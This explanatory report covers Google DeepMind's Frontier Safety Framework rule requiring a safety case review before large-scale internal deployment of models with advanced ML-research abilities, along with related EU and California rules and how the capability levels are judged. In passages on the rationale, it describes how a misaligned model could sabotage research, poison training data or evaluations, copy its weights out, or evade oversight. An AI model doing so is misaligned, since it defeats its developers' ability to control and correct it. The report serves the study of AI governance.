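# Google DeepMind's safety case review for large-scale internal deployment

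## Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the September 2025 rule

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published version 1.0 on May 17, 2024, version 2.0 on February 4, 2025, version 3.0 on September 22, 2025, and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest more than five months later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model under the framework.

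Version 3.0 added a rule about models Google uses internally. Once a model reaches a critical level of ability at machine learning research, Google may deploy it internally on a large scale only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low) and found it adequate. Google had previously promised such reviews only for models about to go on general release.

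Many AI developers publish documents of this kind. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies wrote the early ones voluntarily. Around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a member of the research group GovAI, describes Google DeepMind as the third frontier developer to adopt one. According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, while Google appeared to keep everything in one framework.

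"Rule" here means a commitment that Google wrote for itself and can amend. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) warns in its overview that the company may change its approach as it learns more about future models.

### Capability levels, mitigations and deployments

The framework is organized around critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model, without mitigations, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of abilities a model would need to make one of those paths possible. In version 3.0, for example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with having no generative AI, to add expected harm at a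 severe scale. A model that reaches a level has the relevant abilities, but whether it is dangerous in practice depends on the safeguards around it.

Version 3.0 groups the levels by how the harm would arise. The misuse levels cover people using a model to hurt others through those weapons, cyber attacks or harmful manipulation. The ML research levels cover models that could speed up or automate AI development, which Google DeepMind treats as a threat to society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Version 3.0 also includes an exploratory set of levels for misalignment, the possibility that a model works against human control, but gives no criteria for accepting or refusing that risk.

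Google checks models for the critical levels using what it calls early warning evaluations. These have an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model before it can pass the critical level between assessments. When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most of these plans consist mainly of mitigations.

Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, from thieves who could then strip out its safeguards. Version 3.0 grades security on a scale from the research organization RAND, and recommends level 2 for each misuse level and levels 3 and 4 for the two ML research levels. Deployment mitigations work on a model in use, and include safety training, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. Google needs both kinds, because protecting the weights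 doesn't stop a model from misbehaving when authorized users run it, and Google can't monitor a stolen copy on somebody else's computers. The safety case deals with deployment mitigations. For security, Google relies on penetration tests (staged break-ins) and similar checks of its infrastructure.

Google DeepMind used the terms "external deployment" and "internal deployment" in September 2025 but did not define them until the glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). External deployment means releasing a model to anyone outside Google, whether a few chosen organizations in a private trial or the general public. Internal deployment means releasing it only to Google employees, for internal use. A model that engineers use every day to write code therefore counts as an internal deployment even if no customer ever sees it. Continued work on the model itself is called "further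 development".

Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an assessable argument showing how the severe risks tied to a model's critical capability levels have been reduced to an appropriate level. To be assessable, the argument must set out its claims and evidence so that a reviewer can check the steps and reject the conclusion if they don't hold up. A table of test scores would not qualify without an argument connecting the scores to the size of the remaining risk.

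### How the review duty grew

*Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* already included safety cases, though in a looser role. It set out four deployment levels, numbered 0 to 3, with stronger safeguards at each step. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering. Level 1 added safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous capability, along with periodic red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Level 2 was titled "Safety case with red team validation". At that level, the developer would use a safety case to set a robustness target intended to keep incidents below a predetermined number, and would deploy only after testing showed that the safeguards met the target. Level 3 called for high confidence that nobody could access the capability at all, which Google DeepMind described as an open research problem on the technical side.

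Level 2's measures already included "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments" to guard against inappropriate access by insiders, but nobody had to approve internal use beforehand.

Version 1.0 also did not require Google to write a safety case for any given model. Google DeepMind called the deployment measures illustrative and left matching them to capability levels for later. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) also described that work as still under way in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google made a firm but more general commitment to pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model came near a critical level before suitable mitigations were ready. This was meant to ensure that no model at a critical level was deployed without appropriate safeguards.

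The review became a requirement in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped the deployment levels and applied a procedure derived from the old Level 2 to every misuse level. According to a footnote, the procedure extends naturally to the risks that had called for Level 3 and is worth applying at all critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the same procedure more plainly. Developers build and revise the safeguards and the safety case together. A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case, and general release follows only if that body approves it. Google continues to review and update both the safeguards and the safety case after release. Version 2.0 therefore made release depend on the safety case, which version 1.0 had used to choose a target.

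The release in question was "general availability deployment", which Google DeepMind defined narrowly as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. This definition excluded trials with selected customers and all internal use. The new deployment procedure also had no counterpart to the version 1.0 line about monitoring large internal deployments. Machine learning research was at this point one of three misuse domains, alongside weapons and cyber attacks. The stated concern was what a threat actor might do with a model that could accelerate AI development.

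Version 3.0 widened the review in two ways. It replaced general availability with "external deployments", which brought private trials with outside users under review. It also moved machine learning research from the misuse chapter into its own chapter, where it extended the review to large-scale internal deployments. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced this extension in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explaining briefly that such deployments "can also pose risk" when a model has advanced machine learning research abilities.

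### The text of the 2025 rule

The rule appears in two places in version 3.0. Section 1.6 lists the conditions under which Google accepts the risk of a model at an ML research level. One condition is that deployment mitigations have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level, which is "required only for external deployment and large scale internal deployment, not further development". Another concerns the security of the weights. Section 3.1.2 sets out the procedure, under which "external deployments and large scale internal deployments of a model take place only after" the governance function finds the safety case adequate.

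Put in order, the parts are these:

1. The trigger is a risk assessment indicating that a model has reached an ML research level. There are two such levels, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for fully automating the work of a research team, and either is enough.
2. The covered deployments are all external ones and the large-scale internal ones. Version 3.0 contains no threshold for "large scale", whether in users, computing power or anything else.
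3. The safety case grows up alongside the safeguards. Developers build measures such as monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can do, test them against the risk in both internal and external use, and write up the assessment as a safety case.
4. The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", a body that version 3.0 leaves unnamed. It must find the safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model has reached, and it must do so before the deployment starts. The standard is that the evidence suggests the increase in the likelihood of severe harm has come down to an acceptable level.
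5. Later updates follow if monitoring after deployment makes them necessary. Google may then revise the safety case and the mitigations, and any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance function.

Section 3.1.2 is worded more firmly than section 1.6. Section 1.6 introduces the conditions with "if, for example", so a reader could take them as illustrations of how a model might pass. Section 3.1.2 uses "only after" with no such qualifier, and the case for calling this a precondition for internal use depends on that wording. The fifth part also fits internal use a little awkwardly, because Google DeepMind calls the later checks "post-market monitoring" and a model that only employees use is not on the market. Version 3.0 has no separate account of how Google would gather the same information in-house.

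In April 2026, version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" in the rule and made the safety case a supplement to a broader assessment of the risk that remains after mitigations.

### The rule for misuse levels

A model that reaches a misuse level goes through nearly the same steps, with safeguards, a safety case, a decision by the governance function and later updates. Internal use is where the two rules part. Section 1.6 requires adequate deployment mitigations for a misuse level only before external deployment, and the procedure in section 2.1.2 applies to external deployments alone. Under version 3.0 the duty to hold a review therefore came out like this:

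| What Google does with the model | Model at a misuse level | Model at an ML research level |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it to the public | Review | Review |
| Releases it privately to selected outsiders | Review | Review |
| Deploys it internally on a large scale | No review | Review |
| Deploys it internally on a smaller scale | No review | No review |
| Develops it further | No review | No review |

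So a model that could seriously help with cyber attacks, but had reached no ML research level, could go to every Google employee without a safety case. But the condition on security mitigations applies to the weights of any model at a critical level, whoever is using it.

In a footnote, Google DeepMind attributed the difference to which deployments could lead to severe harm in each category. It gave a fuller explanation in version 3.1, writing that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions effectively address misuse by insiders, so the misuse levels need no further internal safeguards for now. That is Google's own assessment, and it covers malicious employees but not a model that carries out a cyber attack without anyone asking it to. Version 3.0 covered that possibility in its exploratory section on misalignment, which suggested automated monitoring of the model's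 written reasoning as a safeguard in high-stakes internal deployments.

The framework also lists different arguments for the two safety cases. For a misuse level, Google may argue that its release would add little risk because a comparable model from another company is already public with weaker safeguards. The list for the ML research levels replaces this argument with the model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in misaligned ways. The mitigations have to be stronger if the evidence suggests misalignment is likely.

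A single model could reach critical capability levels (CCLs) of both types, but Google DeepMind does not specify which of two passages would then govern its internal deployment. Section 3.1.2 makes large-scale internal deployment depend on the safety case for "each CCL the model has reached," which appears to include the misuse levels. Section 1.6, however, asks for misuse mitigations only before external deployment.

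## Why Google DeepMind brought internal use under review

Google DeepMind briefly explained the change in its September 2025 announcement and in the framework itself, giving only safety reasons and citing no law. But critics had been asking for something similar since January 2025, and over the same months lawmakers and officials in Europe and California were drafting texts that covered internal use. These developments may have influenced the decision, though that is hard to prove.

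### The stated reasons

In the announcement, Flynn and colleagues begin with models that could accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". Such a model poses misuse risks because someone could use its research ability to cause harm. It also poses misalignment risks, which they attribute to its "potential for undirected action" and to the likelihood that developers will build such models into the processes they use to develop and deploy AI. They don't define "undirected action", but it most naturally means acting without instructions.

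Integration makes this an internal matter because a model that helps build other models works on the company's own systems, and can do so before any customer has access to it.

Version 3.0 gives three reasons for having ML research levels. First, research abilities at these levels may indicate a greater ability to undermine human control of models. Second, they may give developers an incentive to deploy models more widely, which raises the risk. Third, outside threat actors could misuse them to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

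Only the first two give much support to an internal review. A model that can undermine human control can do so wherever it runs, including inside Google. The developer also has an incentive to deploy more widely, because if its models speed up its research, it gains by using more of them and giving them more access. A required review restrains that incentive, but only to a limited extent, since the reviewers work for the same company. Proliferation is mostly an external problem, because an outsider needs either a released model or stolen weights, and Google already had external reviews and security mitigations for those.

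A remark elsewhere in version 3.0 supports the internal rule better than any of the three. In its notes on security for acceleration level 1, Google DeepMind expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It uses this to argue against very costly protection of the weights, since a thief would get the model without the workflow. But the developer has the workflow, so if the acceleration happens there, safeguards that apply only to customers would not cover it.

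In April 2026 Google DeepMind made the connection explicit, writing in version 3.1 that misalignment risks "can manifest through internal use".

### The argument, step by step

The announcement compresses the case for internal review into a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A developer uses its most capable research models internally before it releases them.
2. Inside the company, those models work on code, training runs and safeguards.
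3. Severe harm can therefore begin before any release.
4. So a review tied to release comes too late.

There is good evidence that other companies use their models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. The paper gives a figure of three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR had access before the release, and OpenAI may have tested the model for longer. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. It gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access and had no plans at that point to release the model generally.

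None of these examples comes from Google, and the gap varies a lot. A gap of three weeks leaves much less time for things to go wrong than one of six months. But Delaney and colleagues expect the gap to widen for research models, because a company may not want to give competitors a tool that speeds up AI research. The definition of acceleration level 1 also presupposes internal use. A model reaches that level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", and Google says it may judge this partly from its own research progress.

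There is less documentation of what the models do inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) collects statements from executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Executives have commercial reasons to promote their own tools, so these statements are better evidence that models are taking on more internal work than of how much they do.

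Kwon and Casper also note that an internal research system, unlike a public chatbot, may be able to read proprietary code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues say in general terms that internal models can often reach safeguards such as safety evaluation pipelines and security controls.

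Google could keep a model away from its training code or its monitoring tools, and the framework suggests such limits as a safeguard. The second step of the argument therefore describes what is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. A safety case can succeed by showing that it won't happen with this model.

The claim that severe harm can begin before release is the hardest to support, because Google DeepMind sets the bar for severe harm very high. Its April 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A model that writes bad code for a Google engineer is nowhere near that. To cause severe harm, a model would have to act against its developers' intentions, avoid detection, and then either escape the company's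 control or damage something with wide effects.

Delaney and colleagues describe how the damage might spread. A model could poison the synthetic data that developers use to train its successor, or corrupt the training code or the evaluations. The effects could build up over several generations and be difficult to detect. Most of the harm might still come after a release, when the public starts using the damaged successor, but its cause would come before. The third step is easier to defend if it claims only that the cause comes before release, and the argument needs no more than that.

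A review before release might still catch the damaged successor, but the reviewers would be relying on tests and monitoring that an earlier model had a chance to alter. And if a company never releases a model, there is no release review. Both points favor checking the model before it gets wide access.

They don't show that a single review is the right kind of check. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal systems continuously, by retraining them and connecting them to other systems, without the fixed versions that customers expect. A system approved in March may be rather different by June. Google's provision for updating safety cases only partly solves this, because someone first has to notice that the old case no longer holds.

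### The cost of waiting

A review also delays large-scale use of the new model by Google's researchers, and preparing the safety case takes staff time away from other work. Neither the announcement nor version 3.0 gives an estimate of the delay.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that premature mitigations and regulations "can often backfire", removing benefits without a matching reduction in harm. Their example is the airline industry, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For many risks, they prefer to deploy a technology in widening stages, watch for problems, and then tighten the safeguards that turn out to matter. Internal use is an obvious early stage, so a barrier to it could deprive a developer of some of the evidence that is easiest to get.

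Waiting for approval would also delay safety research. Shah and colleagues expect that if AI begins to speed up its own development, developers may need AI to do more of the safety work just to keep pace. Safety teams, like everyone else, would have to work without that help until approval was given.

The same paper also warns that restraint by one developer "may not accomplish very much" if a careless competitor races ahead. Google DeepMind similarly writes in version 3.0 that certain mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

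Shah and colleagues answer the first of these objections themselves. Watching for harms and then tightening safeguards works when society can absorb the harms and learn from them, but a developer can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. They also consider it plausible that automated research will set off a "runaway positive feedback loop", leaving very little time to notice and fix problems. In those conditions, Google would lose a great deal of research to a month's delay, but a fault that went unnoticed for a month would also spread much further.

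The 2025 rule is a compromise between these considerations. It does not cover small-scale internal use, so researchers can still try out a new model without waiting. This preserves much of the early evidence and limits the burden of review. The rule does not address the problem of careless competitors, which no company can solve through its own framework.

### Earlier criticism and research

Delaney and colleagues note that companies committed, around the Seoul summit in May 2024, to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including during training where appropriate. The frameworks that followed still concentrated on release.

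On January 17, 2025, eight months before version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized safety policies that focus on testing before public release. METR named Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's equivalent as examples, and included its own past work in the criticism. METR argued that such testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or agents with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy their own weights to computers outside the company.

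At minimum, METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities "before widespread internal usage". Google's rule has similar timing and calls for a safety case rather than just a test, but its coverage is narrower. METR wanted the tests to cover dangerous capabilities in general, and it also wanted earlier forecasts of model capabilities, better internal monitoring and stronger whistleblower protection. Of the dangers METR listed, Google's internal review mainly addresses misbehaving agents. Google handles theft and misuse by employees mainly through separate controls.

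Google DeepMind published its AGI safety paper on April 2. In it, Shah and colleagues advise developers to treat a model much like an "untrusted insider" by limiting its access, logging what it does and looking for unusual behavior. These measures are for a system already working inside an organization. At the time, though, the paper described the Frontier Safety Framework as how Google put its misuse strategy into practice, and covered the misalignment strategy separately.

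In version 3.0, a footnote to the safeguards for the ML research levels refers readers to section 6 of the April paper, which is about misalignment. The matching footnote for the misuse levels refers to section 5, on misuse. Two of the three people who signed the September announcement, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan, also co-wrote the paper. The footnote on the ML research levels is the clearest documented link between the internal rule and any earlier work, but it only shows where the safeguards came from and doesn't explain why Google decided to require a review before internal deployment.

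Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) on April 17, two weeks after the paper. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, described it as the first report of its kind on the risks and governance of internal deployment. Apollo expects the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Those companies and independent experts think AI may match or surpass human abilities by 2030, which would make internal deployment a major source of both benefits and risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that internal systems may have privileged access and weaker safeguards, and that companies have incentives to use them. It recommends that safety policies cover internal deployment.

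Google DeepMind was already in contact with Apollo by then. On April 2, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that Apollo and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had advised on the misalignment section of the framework's latest version, then version 2.0. Apollo may well have influenced the September rule too, but they credited it only with advising on the earlier section.

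### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, and Google has signed it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2. According to the Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to count as posing "systemic risk".

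How far these rules reach into a company is open to argument. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly settle whether internal use of a general-purpose model is in scope. The Code has several provisions that bear on it:

- Its glossary defines "use" to include use by the company that signed the Code.
- Appendix 1.3.1 lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that a company must assess.
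- Appendix 4.4 requires protection against insider threats, including models that sabotage work or copy themselves out.
- Under Measure 7.1, a company must tell the EU's AI Office how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. In the August 13 version, a developer develops, releases or uses a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. On METR's reading, the Code already made internal use conditional on a risk assessment, and for a wider range of dangers than Google's rule covers.

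The reporting duties are weaker. Kwon and Casper observe that the Code requires a detailed report on a model when a company places it on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators have to rely mainly on the company's general safety framework, which may tell them little about that model.

### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it reviews risk assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The bill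 mentions internal use separately because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as one in which a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

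Those summaries are confidential. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 11, 2025 records that amendments substituted them for public disclosure of assessments of internal models. The bill also doesn't define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, so it doesn't help interpret Google's equally vague phrase "large scale". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticizes existing rules more broadly for touching on internal deployment without specifying what developers should disclose about it.

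SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, but it sets no minimum standard for their safeguards. According to the committee analysis, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, cut from $10 million. If Google's Frontier Safety Framework serves as its framework under SB 53, as the GovAI post suggests, its promise of internal review has been legally binding since the law took effect. Google can still change the framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

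### Whether either text prompted the rule

No source shows that the EU Code or SB 53 caused Google DeepMind to extend its reviews, and Version 3.0 mentions neither. Comparing the legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) with Google's timetable shows that some influence is possible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives SB 53's starting date.

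| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | The Assembly makes its last amendments to SB 53 |
| September 12 | The Assembly passes the bill, 59 to 7 |
| September 13 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 29 to 8 |
| September 22 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 |
| September 23 | The bill goes to the governor |
| September 29 | The governor signs it |
| January 1, 2026 | The law takes effect |

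SB 53's final wording was public more than two weeks before version 3.0 came out, but the governor had not yet signed it. The bill therefore imposed no duty on Google when the company published the rule.

There is better evidence that Google DeepMind had the EU Code in mind for version 3.0 as a whole. Version 3.0 uses the terms "systemic risk", "post-market monitoring" and "model independent information", which also appear in the template METR derived from the Code. It also added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, one of the template's four main systemic risks. None of this overlap is specific to internal deployment, so it is weak evidence of where that part of version 3.0 came from.

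SB 53 is a weaker explanation for the rule than the similar wording suggests. The bill's phrase about extensive internal use covers all catastrophic risks, whereas Google's review of internal use covers only models at an ML research level. A company writing to match the bill would probably have included models that can help with weapons or cyber attacks, or explained why it was leaving them out. Google did explain this in version 3.1, when the law was already in force. Version 3.0 also has no equivalent of the bill's regular summaries on internal use. METR added a section on such reports to its template in November 2025, while revising it to take account of SB 53.

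The safety concern is older than both texts. In version 1.0, released in May 2024, Google DeepMind suggested monitoring large internal deployments, and its researchers had written about misaligned models as insiders before the Commission released the Code. Flynn and colleagues credit version 3.0 as a whole to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from applying the earlier versions, and evolving best practices, but they don't connect the internal rule to any one of these.

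## The capability levels that trigger a review

Under version 3.1 of the framework, a model that has reached either of the two ML research levels needs a safety case review before any high-risk internal deployment, such as using it to automate machine learning research. In version 3.0 the duty applied to large-scale internal deployment instead. Google DeepMind kept the definitions of both levels unchanged between the two versions:

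- A model reaches acceleration level 1 if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and, as a result, AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- A model reaches automation level 1 if it can "fully automate the work of any team" of Google researchers who are trying to make AI more capable, and if its total cost is about the same as theirs ("approximately comparable all-inclusive costs").

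Acceleration level 1 concerns an effect that has already happened, while automation level 1 concerns an ability. A model that made every researcher much faster could reach the acceleration level without being able to replace a single team. Google DeepMind explained in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the two abilities would probably appear together, but that each has its own level because either one alone could raise some of the risks.

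Neither definition contains a number. In the same document, Google DeepMind lists the dangers it had in mind, including the concentration of economic or geopolitical power and progress too fast for human oversight. It calls these scenarios abstract, uncertain and without historical data, so it did not try to calculate how much harm a given model would add. Instead, it set the levels where it saw, "in a holistic sense", a real need for stronger mitigations. That is a fair reason for vague definitions, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell when a review is required.

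### What counts as substantial acceleration

Google DeepMind was once more specific. Both levels have changed since the first version of the framework:

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab if deployed widely, e.g. tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of human labor costs |
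| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster (e.g. 2x) than in 2020–2024 | Can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost, compared with people using AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) | Has been used to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster than historical rates | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost |

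The figures of three times and two times measure different things, so the drop does not necessarily lower the bar. Google DeepMind applied the first to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, and the second to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. If half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing, a model that tripled the first half and left the second alone would double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), so both figures would describe the same model. If algorithms contributed only a quarter, tripling that part would raise the total by only half.

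In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the "2x" without replacing it, so it is unclear whether a 30% speed-up would count as substantial. The figures in the earlier versions were only examples and never bound Google to a precise cut-off, but they gave readers a rough idea of how large a change would matter.

"Historical rates" has a similar gap, because version 2.0 fixed the comparison period at 2020 to 2024 and the later versions name no period. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year up to 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 20 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be twice as fast as in the early period but only a third faster than in 2025. If Google moved the baseline forward every year, a steady acceleration might never look substantial, even after progress had become several times faster than it used to be.

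Google DeepMind also doesn't specify whose progress counts. In version 1.0 it mentioned both a leading lab and other AI research groups, but the current definition refers only to "AI progress". Google's plan to use information about its own research suggests that the company mainly means its own progress.

The acceleration has to result from using the model, but progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people. Several models may also contribute. Five successive models that each made research 15% faster would together double its speed (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), though none would have done so alone. The sensible reading is that the fifth model has reached the level, because Google would be working at twice the old speed with that model in use. Someone who wanted to avoid a review could argue that no single model had accelerated progress substantially.

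### What counts as automating a team

"Can fully automate the work of any team" could mean that the model must be able to automate the work of every team, or of at least one. The first reading is more natural, and it fits version 2.0, where the model had to automate the whole process of AI research and development. On that reading, a model that could automate the work of every team but one would remain below the level, while on the second, it would reach the level if it could automate only the work of the team with the most routine tasks.

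The definition covers only teams "focused on improving AI capabilities", which presumably excludes safety teams. It is less clear whether it includes chip designers or the engineers who keep training runs going, whose work improves AI capabilities indirectly. "Fully" is the strictest word in the definition. If a model does nearly everything but a researcher still has to choose the experiments, the team's work is not fully automated, no matter how little time the researcher spends on it.

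The cost condition is hard to apply because Google DeepMind doesn't list which costs it would include. An all-inclusive figure for a human team could cover salaries, benefits, offices and the computing power used in experiments. For a model, it could cover the cost of running it, the engineering needed to set it up and the time people spend checking its work.

The current text also no longer specifies what kind of team to compare the model with. Version 2.0 compared it with people who already had AI tools. For example, a hypothetical team might cost $10 million a year without AI tools, while a smaller team with them could produce the same work for $7 million. A model that does the whole job for $10 million would cost the same as the first team but over 40% more than the second, so whether it has reached the capability level could depend on which team is used.

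There is a reasonable case for including cost, since a model that costs twenty times as much as the researchers it replaces can't run in large numbers and so won't speed up research very much. But a company in a hurry might pay a premium to finish a year's work in a month, and a model's ability to evade oversight doesn't depend on its price. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so a model could move from below the level to above it without any change in its weights.

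Google DeepMind acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". For these two levels, that includes deciding what the wording of the levels means. The GovAI post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. That criticism applies especially to these levels, because there is no published figure to check the judgment against.

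### How Google judges whether a model has reached a level

Google DeepMind starts with early warning evaluations. For Gemini 3 Pro, it used RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk and colleagues with seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that require internet access and ran the model 24 times on each of the others, with a limit of two hours per run. To estimate what the model could do with up to 16 attempts, or 32 hours in total, it drew repeated samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. For one task, the model doesn't have access to its score and so can't select its best result, so Google DeepMind used the average score instead.

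The tests measure the ability to automate research, so they apply directly to the automation level. Google DeepMind also used the result to judge acceleration. It treated RE-Bench as a "leading indicator" of the ability to speed up research, because the tasks are a narrow part of what AI researchers do and a model that does badly on them is unlikely to help much with the rest. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold for automation, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress.

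A low score is decent evidence that a model is far from both levels, but a high score shows only that it is good at a handful of short, well-defined tasks. It is weak evidence that the model can choose research questions or coordinate a project over months. Inferring acceleration from automation is also somewhat at odds with having two levels. Google DeepMind separated them because one ability might appear without the other. For example, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity might still do poorly when left to work alone.

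Such tests are also getting harder to build. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Once models do well on the available tests, Google has to rely on other evidence.

Google DeepMind uses the speed of its own research as one source of such evidence because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. If its own researchers, who have a strong incentive to succeed, can't get a model to speed up their work, other people probably can't either. With weapons or cyber attacks, by contrast, outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model, so Google has to allow for abilities that its tests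 missed.

Google's own experience with a model is fairly strong evidence for internal deployment. It is the most relevant evidence available, because the risk comes from what the model does in Google's hands. It is weaker evidence when Google is deciding whether to release a model, because a rival lab might be better at using it. Records of real research also capture slow parts of the work that benchmarks leave out, such as waiting for large training runs or deciding which results to believe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) drew on evidence about the whole research process for its finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration", even as some parts of the work were becoming automated.

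But research speed is difficult to measure, as METR found when it studied Anthropic. METR had unusually good access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

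Google DeepMind's old example of a substantial acceleration, 2x, falls in the middle of that interval. If Google had the same evidence about one of its own models, it could not say with any confidence whether the model had reached the level. A cautious reviewer would treat the level as reached, but waiting would also be defensible.

### The timing problem

Google must hold the review before the deployment, whether the rule covers large-scale use, as in version 3.0, or high-risk use, as in version 3.1. Yet Google can't observe that a model has accelerated AI progress until people have used the model, and in most cases a lot of people would have to use it before the effect on the company's progress was big enough to notice. Applied literally to the acceleration level, the rule would work as follows:

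1. Google finishes a new model. Nobody has used it for research, so it can't have reached the acceleration level.
2. Unless the model has reached some other level in the framework, Google considers it acceptable for deployment and may give it to all its researchers without a safety case.
3. The researchers work faster, and AI progress speeds up.
4. Some months later the speed-up is visible in Google's figures, and the company concludes that the model has reached the level.
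5. A review is now due before a deployment that has already taken place.

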